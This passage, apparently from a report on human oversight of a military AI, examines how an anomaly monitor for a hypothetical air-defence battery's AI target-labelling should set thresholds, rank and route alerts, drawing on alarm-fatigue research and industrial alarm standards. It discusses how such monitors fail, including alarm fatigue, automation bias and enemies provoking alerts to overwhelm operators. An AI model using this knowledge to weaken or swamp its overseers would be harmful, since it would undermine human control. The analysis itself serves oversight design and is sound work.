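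The monitor can apply the same rule moment by moment, and should alert when the odds that an anomaly is present exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed warning. At a ratio of 1 to 5,000, a probability of 0.02 per cent would be enough. Bartroff and Tartakovsky give a related rule for a monitor that can wait for more data. The threshold rises with the prior odds that nothing is wrong and with the harm from a false alarm, and it falls as the penalty for each further observation increases. An anomaly is more likely when a battery has just received new software or is being jammed, so its monitor should then alert on less evidence than usual.

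Most false alarms take up only a few seconds of attention, but one that makes the operator veto the engagement of a real attacker could lead to the deaths of everyone at the defended site. A missed anomaly could kill a friendly aircrew. An officer may well raise the serious objection that these harms can't be put on one scale. Killing one's own side by mistake is a different kind of wrong from failing to stop an enemy, and the number of lives lost doesn't capture the difference. Giving a shootdown a numerical weight might also make it look like an expected loss.

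Any alert threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed warning and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Suppose that one false alarm in 10,000 lets an attacker through, that the others do no harm, and that every late or missed warning loses a friendly aircraft. Of the three settings, the hourly one is then the best choice only if losing the aircraft is between about a quarter as bad and twice as bad as letting an attacker through. An engineer who picks the hourly setting because it seems reasonable has made that judgement without noticing. These numbers are invented too, but engineers can do the same calculation for any real battery with measured rates.

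Instead of naming a ratio, a commander could set a firm limit, such as no more than one false alarm an hour, and ask for the shortest delay within it. Lorden framed the problem this way, and a limit may be easier to defend in public. But choosing one false alarm an hour over one a day still implies a ratio. This doesn't establish which ratio is right, or that a single number can express what is at stake. However, a commander who declines to choose a ratio leaves the choice to whoever configures the software.

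That is a good reason to put the ratio, or the limit, in writing under a commander's name. The commander knows what the battery is defending and how many friendly aircraft are expected, and is accountable for both kinds of error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends listing each monitored condition with its threshold, the required response, the response deadline and the authority responsible for resolving the event. For the battery, the entry should also include the expected number of false alarms and the share of warnings likely to be late, since few commanders could judge a threshold of 8.2 on its own.

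The entry also needs a review date. A threshold chosen for the missile attacks that the Patriot's planners expected in 2003 would have been wrong for a sky full of allied aircraft. Someone must have the job of noticing when conditions change. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division, at the time of the Tempe crash, had no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

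## How false alarms change what operators do

Each false alarm can weaken the operator's response to the next alert. At one false alarm an hour, the hypothetical battery's operators would hear 720 false alarms for every real anomaly, and they may treat the real alert as another false one.

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after many that needed no action. The term describes behaviour, so an operator who finds the alerts irritating but still acts on them promptly does not have it. True alerts can also contribute to it if they need no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for a month. Of 168 true alarms for a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93 per cent concerned episodes too short to treat. In the battery, a correct alert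 about a mislabelled aircraft would likewise need no action if the aircraft had already turned away.

### Three causes and their remedies

Operators may learn to distrust the alerts, be too busy to answer them, or stop noticing a signal they have heard too often.

| Cause | What the operator does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Notices the alert but doubts it, so checks at length or ignores it | A more accurate monitor, and evidence the operator can check quickly |
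| Workload | Believes the alert but is busy with other alerts or tasks | Fewer alerts, or more people to answer them |
| Dulled perception | Does not notice the alert | A signal that stands out more or varies |

A designer who misjudges why operators ignore an alert can easily choose a useless remedy. A louder signal may reach an operator who no longer notices the old one, but it will only annoy an operator who thinks the alert is false.

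The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, is a well-known case of operators distrusting error messages. Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, retells it in a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. In one accident, an operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses. A more prominent message would hardly have helped, because the operators saw every message and pressed the key anyway.

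Workload can cause the same failure in people who trust their alerts. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of hospital studies, intensive care nurses spend 35 per cent of their working time responding to alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, of teams that guard computer networks. These teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67 per cent of them, and report that 83 per cent are false. By those figures, they handle about 1,480 alerts a day and receive only about 760 true ones, so a monitor without false alarms would also solve their workload problem. Where most alerts are true, teams would need fewer alerts or more staff.

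It is harder to prove that false alarms make operators less likely to notice later ones. Drew and colleagues describe a patient in an American hospital whose monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The nurses may not have noticed the alarms, or they may have heard them, assumed they were false and forgotten them. They would have given investigators the same answer in either case.

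To tell the causes apart, a designer can measure how soon operators look at an alert and how long they then take to act. Looking promptly but checking for a long time before acting suggests distrust. Looking late suggests dulled perception if the operator had nothing else to do. If the operator was busy, a late look is ambiguous, because the operator may have heard the alert and decided it could wait.

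### Experiments on distrust

Distrust is the best studied of the three causes, usually under the name "cry wolf effect". In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz investigated it in a series of experiments that began with simple threats and became more complex. Later researchers studied alarms that people had to act on while doing something else.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues reported that people tend to respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true, a pattern called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75 per cent is right only

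0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

of the time. In the battery, where about one alert in 760 is true at the hourly setting, an operator who acted on one alert in 760 would almost certainly ignore the true one.

However, the battery's operator can check the aircraft's route, height and identification signal instead of guessing. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on people who could check in this way. In it, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alert for failures, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alerts that were 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Each pilot encountered ten failures. These are the results for failures that occurred while the pilots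 were inspecting a target.

| Alert | Failures detected | Average response time | Average time to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s |

The alert prone to false alarms missed only one of the ten failures, but pilots who had it detected fewer than half of the failures that came when they were busy, and would have done better without it. When they were not busy, they detected every failure and responded in about 3 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for pilots who had no alert.

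Distrust is the most likely explanation. All the groups had the same flying to do, and the alert prone to false alarms gave only three, which is surely too few for pilots to stop noticing the sound. The pilots whose alert was prone to misses had little reason to doubt it when it sounded, and they looked at the gauges within 4 seconds. But the researchers had told the pilots which kind of error to expect, so some of the distrust probably came from the briefing rather than experience.

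Wickens and colleagues estimate that false alarms made pilots spend an extra 7.5 seconds checking the gauges before responding. That estimate is doubtful because pilots with no alert took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to respond, which is impossible if both averages cover the same failures. Measured by response times alone, pilots took about 18 seconds longer with false alarms than with a perfect alert. If the battery's typical operator were delayed as much, the response would take about 41 seconds instead of 23, exceeding the entire 40-second budget even if the monitor raised its alert instantly. The delay at a weapon console could be shorter or longer, but a designer cannot assume that an operator who distrusts the alerts will respond as fast as one who trusts them.

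### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses harm the operator's work in different ways. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when none does. The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

The drone pilots' eye movements partly fit that theory. In quiet periods, pilots with a perfect alert spent 5.7 per cent of their time looking at the gauges, and those with no alert spent 13 per cent. Pilots whose alert was prone to misses spent 18.6 per cent, presumably because they did not trust it to catch every failure. This left them less attention for small targets on the ground, and they found 61 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent for pilots with no alert, although the differences between groups were only marginally significant. But pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms still spent 11.3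 per cent of their time on the gauges, only slightly less than those with no alert, even though their alert caught nearly every failure.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory with many more errors. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 scored trials contained a failure. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The alert prone to misses never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures.

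In the joystick experiment, students with a perfect alert took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alert, and those with an alert prone to misses took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance. Students with an alert prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students who had no alert at all. They also steered worse than students with a perfect alert, even before any alert sounded, which means false alarms had reduced their reliance as well. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had concluded from two earlier drone experiments that compliance and reliance were relatively independent. The joystick experiment is the better test because it produced over 30 errors of one kind, while the drone studies typically produced two or three. However, it had only about eight students in each group.

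About 56 per cent of the false-alarm-prone alerts were true, so if the students had followed the matching strategy, they would have accepted about 56 per cent of true and false alerts alike. Instead, they accepted 93 per cent of the true ones and 35 per cent of the false ones, which they could have done only by checking the gauge. Their distrust slowed them more than it reduced their accuracy. The delay would be tolerable for a battery with seconds to spare, but the invented battery has few.

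An operator who hears many false alarms may respond late to the true alert and watch everything else less closely in the meantime. Designers generally prefer false alarms to misses because they reasonably consider an unnecessary alert the safer error, but these experiments suggest that it is less safe than it looks.

### The 70 per cent figure

Designers often cite a rule that an automated aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

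Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. They dropped studies without a suitable comparison, added newer ones and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave the line

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

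where the effect is the improvement over working without the aid, measured in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65 per cent, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 per cent, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation in effects.

The evidence that an unreliable aid does harm is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that people performed worse with the aid, and both came from the group that ran the drone and joystick experiments. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies there would be no crossover point to estimate.

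For the battery there is a bigger problem, which is how the synthesis defines reliability:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) ÷ all events.

When anomalies are rare, correct silences far outnumber all other results. The battery's monitor takes one reading a second, or 2,592,000 readings in 30 days. If each reading counts as an event, the monitor is about 99.97 per cent reliable even with 720 false alarms, although nearly every alert is false. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65 per cent mark when they counted a large set of correct silences and failed when they counted none. A supplier's claim that a monitor is "well above 70 per cent reliable" therefore means very little unless the supplier also explains how correct silences were counted.

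Precision would be a more natural measure, but nobody has established a cut-off for it. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one of their studies, only 23 per cent of the alerts were true, yet the aid still improved performance considerably. The participants had nothing to do except search a display, so they had time to check each alert. The result might have been quite different if a second task had demanded their attention.

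### Hospitals and control rooms

Hospitals have the largest known burden of alarms. Drew and colleagues counted 381,560 audible alarms in one month, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 abnormal heart-rhythm alarms for the study and found that 88.8 per cent were false. At its hourly setting, the battery's monitor would raise about an eighth as many alarms as a single hospital bed, but only one in 760 would be true, compared with about one in nine of the heart-rhythm alarms. The battery's operators would therefore have less alarm work than the nurses, but much more reason to distrust each alarm.

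The study by Drew and colleagues set out to measure alarms rather than nurses' behavior, although other authors sometimes cite it as evidence that false alarms slow nurses down. A 2015 study in a children's hospital by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues offers better evidence. It linked exposure to more alarms that needed no action with slower responses to later ones. The nurses with the most alarms may also have been the busiest, so the link could reflect workload, distrust of the alarms, or both.

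It's also unclear how closely alarm fatigue depends on the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on exactly how the two are related. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in 2024 and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But the small survey relied on nurses' ratings of their own fatigue, so it could easily have missed a difference in how they respond to alarms.

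Air traffic control provides the strongest evidence against a general cry wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not leave true alerts unanswered or respond to them late more often, nor did they lose the required separation between aircraft more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

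The controllers coped and the students did not, although 53 per cent of the controllers' alerts were true and 56 per cent of the students' were, so precision alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft. When an alert sounded, many of them knew whether it was true, and some had already dealt with it. The students had to turn away from another task and work out what the gauge meant. The controllers were also experienced professionals. The comparison between facilities could not detect a cry wolf effect that was equally strong at all of them.

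Like the controllers, the battery's operator watches aircraft, but the operator cannot tell from a track's position on the screen whether its label is right. In this respect the operator is more like the students. Displaying the evidence for and against the label beside the track could let the operator judge the label before the alert sounds.

The battery would also have far more false alarms for each true one than the controllers in that study had. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in the same kind of airspace were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so they may have counted some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. The closest match to the battery is in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic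 controllers' situation awareness* (2024), where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 false. Controllers who do well when half their alerts are true might do much worse when only two in 315 are.

### When alerts are very rare

Raising the threshold until false alarms almost disappear would make the alerts in the battery too slow. Even with a much better monitor, operators who hardly ever hear an alert may stop checking the system themselves. Researchers call this complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias.

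In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of error that reveals each. After a long run of correct performance, the automation either gives wrong advice, which tests for automation bias, or gives no advice when it should, which tests for complacency. The battery could produce both errors at once if the AI labels a friendly aircraft hostile and the monitor gives no warning. An operator who trusts both systems then has no reason to check further. Shaw and Nave's participants, who got no warning of the AI's errors, usually followed its wrong answers.

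Relying on automation is sometimes the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer controls the launch more safely than they could, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The battery's operator can't trust the machine this way, because the operator is responsible for catching its occasional errors.

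Trust in AI also depends on how much people know about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment in which members of the public in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. Participants with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators trust the system too much. But the participants were civilians answering a survey, so the result is a reason to test operators after training rather than to withhold training.

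Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that people supervising several drones in a simulated surveillance mission depended less on the automation over time on one task. A long uneventful watch may therefore make some operators trust the system less, or change how they do the work.

After months without an alert, an operator may not believe the first real one. The operator has long seen the AI work properly, so a fault in the monitor can seem more likely than a fault in the AI. If the battery had only one false alarm a month and four crews shared the watch equally, each crew would hear about three false alarms a year. Each would also hear about three true ones if anomalies occurred once a month, but in a well-tested system they would be rarer, and many operators would finish their service without hearing a true alert.

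Petrov was right to doubt a rare threat alert, but an operator who applied the same doubt to a rare anomaly alert could let the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft.

False alarms are a bad way to keep operators alert, because they teach people that alerts are wrong. Exercises with realistic anomalies teach the opposite, because operators hear correct alerts and learn what would have happened if they had ignored them. Conklin and colleagues propose something similar for the cyber-defence display on a submarine. The software would handle routine alerts itself but regularly send some to the operator for review, to keep them in practice. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, and too many reviews would add to the workload that the software is meant to reduce.

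### How far the findings apply to weapons crews

None of these studies measured how a weapons crew responds to anomaly alerts after a long run of false ones. The experiments mostly tested students, and the field studies tested nurses and air traffic controllers. Conklin and colleagues describe a sailor on a submarine who learns to ignore a display full of alerts that the crew cannot fix at sea, but only as an illustration, without measurements. Armed forces may well have relevant unpublished data from exercises.

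The experiment with the most relevant task, one of those that Rein and colleagues pooled, had students identify targets in simulated combat with an imperfect aid. When 80 per cent of the aid's alerts were true, the students did significantly better than without it. At 67 per cent they also did better on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but the students had no other task and no one was attacking them.

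Training could make crews respond better than students. As Kahn notes, armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems, through testing, procedures and rigorous training. They can drill operators to check two or three specific facts after every alert, which should reduce the time that distrustful operators spend checking. But training cannot easily persuade operators to take every alert seriously when they get 720 false alarms a month.

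Higher stakes could raise or lower compliance with anomaly alerts. A crew that knows a mistake may kill its own side's pilots will probably take more care than a student earning nine dollars an hour. But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was heading straight for them, so vetoing the engagement because of an alert that is usually false would have meant risking their own lives. Fear might reduce compliance in the engagements where the alerts matter most.

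Stress probably makes distrust more harmful. Conklin and colleagues cite research finding that moderate stress improves performance, while overwhelming stress narrows attention and impairs judgement. In Wohleber et al.'s simulation, participants with high distress performed worse when the task was more demanding. In the drone experiment, false alarms were harmful mainly when the pilots were busy, and a crew under attack would be both busy and stressed.

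Crews, like other people, probably learn from an alarm's record and check more slowly once they distrust it. The size of the delay is unknown, and using a figure from student pilots or nurses would make the estimate look more precise than it is. A force can measure the delay only by testing operators who have worked for weeks with the monitor at its real false alarm rate. Operators tested on their first day with the system will probably respond faster than they will later.

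## Deciding which alerts reach the operator

A crew can receive more alerts than it can answer, even if it believes every one. In the hypothetical battery, a single operator's console has to show threat alerts, anomaly alerts and ordinary faults in the radar, launchers and communications. Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have agreed on limits for how many alarms one person should receive.

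### Alarm limits in industry

The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a British guide (*Alarm Systems*, 4th ed., EEMUA, 2024), and ISA-18.2, an American standard. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) gives the first edition of EEMUA 191's ratings, which apply to one operator's console.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 on average | Very likely acceptable |
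| Normal running | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| After a major upset | More than 100 | Operator very likely to abandon the system |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it lasts until fewer than five arrive in a ten-minute period. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target for each console of less than 1 per cent of the time in a flood.

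A separate rule determines which signals may be alarms. Dunn and Sands (2020), in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*, define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. In the battery, "the AI may have mislabelled this track" qualifies as an alarm because the operator can check the track and veto. "Average confidence is slightly lower this week" belongs in an engineer's log, since the operator can do nothing about it during a watch.

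The rate limits come largely from the practical experience of the companies whose staff wrote them. VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, acknowledges this in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* and calls for more research on operators. The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

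The limit for upsets has somewhat better support. Researchers watched video recordings of plant operators in simulator training and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to answer. If operators should be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time, each alarm needs about 61 seconds (49 ÷ 0.8), which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* mentions another study, in which researchers saw no effect on operators below that rate.

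Few plants meet the limit for upsets. About a third of the 37 consoles that Reising and Montgomery studied met the target for normal running. Only two came close to the limit for upsets, perhaps because those two had no serious upset during the study. At 24 of the consoles, more than 100 alarms arrived in at least one ten-minute period. Companies in the study complained that the limits were "devoid of context", since they are the same for a small, simple unit and a large, complicated one.

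### Why combat breaks the limits

At its hourly setting, the battery's monitor stays well below the industrial limit, even though only about one alert in 760 is true. The limits apply to the number of alarms, regardless of whether they are worth answering.

Averages also hide bursts. Suppose the AI mislabels two friendly aircraft at the same moment, and the monitor raises both alerts after its average delay of 16 seconds. A typical operator acts on the first alert 38 seconds after the error, and the battery cancels that launch a second later, just inside the 40-second budget. The operator then needs 15 seconds to decide about the second aircraft and 2 to act, and the battery takes 1 to respond, so the second veto takes effect at 56 seconds, 16 seconds too late. Two alarms after an upset would be a light load in a refinery. For the battery, a more useful limit is the number of urgent alerts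 that can wait for one operator at once, which is one with these invented times.

Industrial plants also have automatic protection behind the operator, which the battery may lack. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that after an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant "should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm". A weapon that fires unless someone vetoes the shot relies on that response when its AI is wrong. A designer who adopts the industrial limits without automatic protection therefore leaves out one of industry's safeguards.

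### Ranking by consequence

When several alerts arrive together, their ranking determines which one the operator sees first. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that nearly all military systems rank alerts by anomaly score, which measures how far a reading is from normal. It proposes ranking them on two axes, signal strength and the affected function's current importance to the mission.

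The article gives no formula, but the simplest is to multiply the two. Here are four alerts from the battery, with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Alert | Signal strength | Importance | Product | Order by signal alone | Order by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan in the spare console runs far too fast | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1st | 3rd |
| A track labelled hostile sends a friendly IFF reply | 8 | 10 | 80 | 2nd | 1st |
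| The maintenance log fills slightly faster than usual | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3rd | 4th |
| The radar's calibration drifts slightly | 3 | 9 | 27 | 4th | 2nd |

The radar's drift could corrupt the label of every aircraft in the sky, while the fan only cools an unused console. Ranking alerts by signal strength alone would still put the fan at the top and the radar at the bottom.

Weak signals in a vital function should reach the operator, because a slowly developing anomaly is weakest when it starts, and hiding weak signals would hide the earliest warnings. If the battery's monitor reported the calibration drift only once it was obvious, the operator might have no more than the last 40 seconds to respond.

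Multiplying the scores can still rank the drift below the fan. If the drift scored 0.9 instead of 3, its product would be only 8.1, less than the fan's. A safer rule is that an alert about a minor function, however strong its signal, can never outrank one about a vital function. Most weak signals are false alarms, though, so this rule could interrupt the operator needlessly. The software could reduce these interruptions by looking for more evidence first, for instance by comparing the drifting radar's bearings with those from a second radar.

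The two axes also leave out time. VanCamp says process engineers usually set an alarm's priority by combining the severity of the consequences with the time available to act. For the battery, that puts the IFF contradiction ahead of the drift even if both are equally important, because the missile launches in seconds and the calibration can wait a few minutes. VanCamp also advises judging severity by the direct consequence of inaction. If engineers assume that every later safeguard will fail too, nearly every alarm becomes critical and the priorities stop being useful.

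The Cove's article supports its case with the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had shifted steering control from one bridge station to another without the helmsman realising, and they responded to a steering failure that did not exist while the ship turned into traffic. The ship's systems had the information about which station was in control, but the crew did not take it in. The collision is a good argument for making vital information conspicuous, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking scheme, because the article does not describe a less important alert that pushed this information down a list. The article also does not report any trial of the scheme.

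### Changing the weights and showing the reasons

An alert's importance depends on what the battery is doing. If the main console fails and the operator moves to the spare one, the overheating fan could disable the only means of giving a veto. The alert's importance might then rise from 1 to 8, and its product from 9 to 72, although the fan has not changed. A fault in the IFF receiver matters most when friendly aircraft are returning to base.

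Industry calls this state-based alarming. The software detects whether equipment is starting up, running or stopped, then changes its alarm settings and priorities to match (NIH, *Alarm Management*, 2022). According to exida, a safety consultancy, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of such alarms as a contributing factor in a 2018 gas well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma.

However, changing the weights by phase can also cause errors. If the battery's software still has "no friendly aircraft expected" as its current phase when a patrol comes home early, it will rank the IFF alerts too low just when the operator most needs them. The console should therefore show the phase and let the operator correct it. When the phase is uncertain, the software can give each alert the highest weight it has in any phase that might apply.

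Each alert should include the reason for its rank. The radar alert could read, "Ranked high because it affects all labels. Bearings differ from the second radar by 0.3 degrees." An operator who knows that the crew has just moved the second radar can then dismiss the alert for a good reason. A bare "priority 2" would give the operator nothing to check. The operator may not have time to read two sentences in the last 40 seconds, so the explanation is most useful for slower problems and for reviews after the watch.

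### When the ranking is wrong

The strongest objection to ranking alerts by consequence is that someone has to predict the consequences. If they underestimate an important alert, the system will hide it every time. If alerts are left unranked, the operator has at least some chance of noticing each one.

Dunn and Sands report that one of them worked at a company where a well-known consultancy reviewed the alarms and removed critical ones, which led to incidents serious enough to report to the authorities. Weapons planners can make a similar mistake. Those who prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks would probably have given little weight to any sign that a "missile" was really an aircraft.

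The first safeguard is to rank alerts without deleting any. A low-ranked alert should stay on a list that the operator can open, and the system should record when it appeared and why it ranked low. Operators and engineers who know the battery should set the ranking weights, as The Cove's article recommends, instead of having a model derive them from its training data. The operator also needs a way to override a rank.

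Engineers can test new weights before using them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking a plant's alarms from the past month or year and working out what operators would have seen under the proposed settings. For the battery, engineers could replay recorded exercises and check where the ranking would have placed every alert that turned out to matter. But recordings contain only past failures, so someone outside the design team should invent a few that the team's consequence model leaves out and check how low the resulting alerts rank.

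### Other ways to reduce the load

Ranking changes the order of the alerts but leaves their number the same. Other methods reduce the number or share out the work.

| Method | What it gains | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping alerts with one cause | One alert instead of many | A separate fault in the same group |
| Suppressing the effects of a known fault | Less clutter after a failure | A new fault with the same symptoms |
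| Grading alerts by likelihood | Earlier notice of possible anomalies | Real anomalies that stay in the lower grade |
| Routing to a second person | Two alerts handled at once | An alert that each person leaves to the other |
| Escalating unacknowledged alerts | A second chance if the operator is busy | An alert that someone acknowledged without understanding |

When a pump stops, a badly designed plant may raise separate alarms for the pump, the low flow and the low pressure. VanCamp's ideal is one alarm for each event. If the battery's radar drifts and puts twelve labels in doubt, the operator should get one alert about the radar, with the twelve tracks listed under it. But if one of those aircraft also has a wrong label for another reason, correcting the radar would leave it at risk. The alert should also show the deadline of its most urgent track, because the operator might otherwise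 take it for a routine calibration message and miss an aircraft that the battery is about to engage.

Suppression is riskier, because the operator sees nothing. Suppose the crew switches off the second radar for repairs and the software suppresses every alert about missing data from it. This is sensible at first, but if jamming then affects the radar's data link, the crew won't find out, because it already expects the data to be missing. Plants let an operator "shelve" a troublesome alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. The battery's software should likewise restore every suppressed alert after a limited time, or as soon as the original fault ends if that happens first.

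Graded alerts distinguish a possible anomaly from a probable one. The battery's monitor could report a possible anomaly at its ten-minute threshold and a probable one at its hourly threshold. The first notice would then come 3 to 4 seconds earlier on average, according to the formula used to set those thresholds. But the lower grade would raise false alarms over 30 days from 720 to about 4,320. Operators might reasonably learn to ignore the lower-grade alerts, and would then gain nothing from the earlier notice.

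Adding a second person is the most direct way to handle simultaneous alerts. If two typical operators each take one of the mislabelled aircraft, both vetoes take effect at 39 seconds. The software must assign each alert to a named person, or both may work on the same alert. The second person must also be easy to reach. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, could not easily reach battalion headquarters.

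Escalation sends an alert to someone else if the first person does not acknowledge it, and it takes longer than designers may expect. Suppose the battery waits 10 seconds for an acknowledgement, which is how long display and noticing take with a slow operator. The second person then typically needs 23 seconds. With 16 seconds for detection, the veto takes effect at 49 seconds, 9 seconds after the launch. So for a mislabelled aircraft, the alert has to go to both people at once. Escalation is better suited to the calibration drift, where a 10-second wait makes little difference. In either case, pressing "acknowledge" should pause the escalation only briefly, because an operator may press it just to silence the noise.

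### Adjusting alerts to the operator's load

In a paper for a September 2026 workshop, Conklin and colleagues propose changing how many alerts reach a submarine's cyber-defence operator according to how busy that person probably is. They estimate the operator's workload from the boat's own data, because body-worn sensors would be impractical on a submarine. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked contacts or three manoeuvres within an hour would each set the workload to "high".

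The proposed software would then choose among four actions for each alert. It could handle and log the alert itself, ask the operator to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full check, or send the case to experts ashore when communications allow. As the load rises, an alert must be riskier to reach the operator.

A busy crew can still be under cyber-attack, so the proposal estimates exposure to attack separately from workload. The exposure estimate rises when the boat's outside connections are active. High workload raises the alert threshold only for low-value alerts, while high exposure lowers the threshold regardless of workload. A boat evading a torpedo with its outside connections closed would therefore get fewer minor alerts, and one in a routine communications period would get more.

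Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this. They call their central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and they describe their load rules as candidates that need calibration. The estimate covers the whole control room, so it would be the same for a rested sailor and an exhausted one. A force could test the idea cheaply by recording the estimated load during exercises and checking whether operators miss more alerts when the estimate is high.

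The scheme would need changes for an air-defence battery. A submarine can close its outside connections, but a working radar constantly receives signals that an enemy may have shaped. The battery's exposure would therefore nearly always be high enough to trigger the rule that lowers the threshold, and the scheme would spare the operator few alerts.

### Alerts that an enemy provokes

An enemy who can produce strange signals can also use them to trigger alerts. Decoys or interference might tire a crew over several days or crowd the console during an attack. In the invented battery, a typical operator takes 19 seconds to notice an alert and decide what to do, so about three alerts a minute would take up all of their time.

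A more accurate monitor may not solve this problem. If interference is distorting the radar data, the alerts about it are true, so removing false alarms would still leave the crew with too many alerts to answer.

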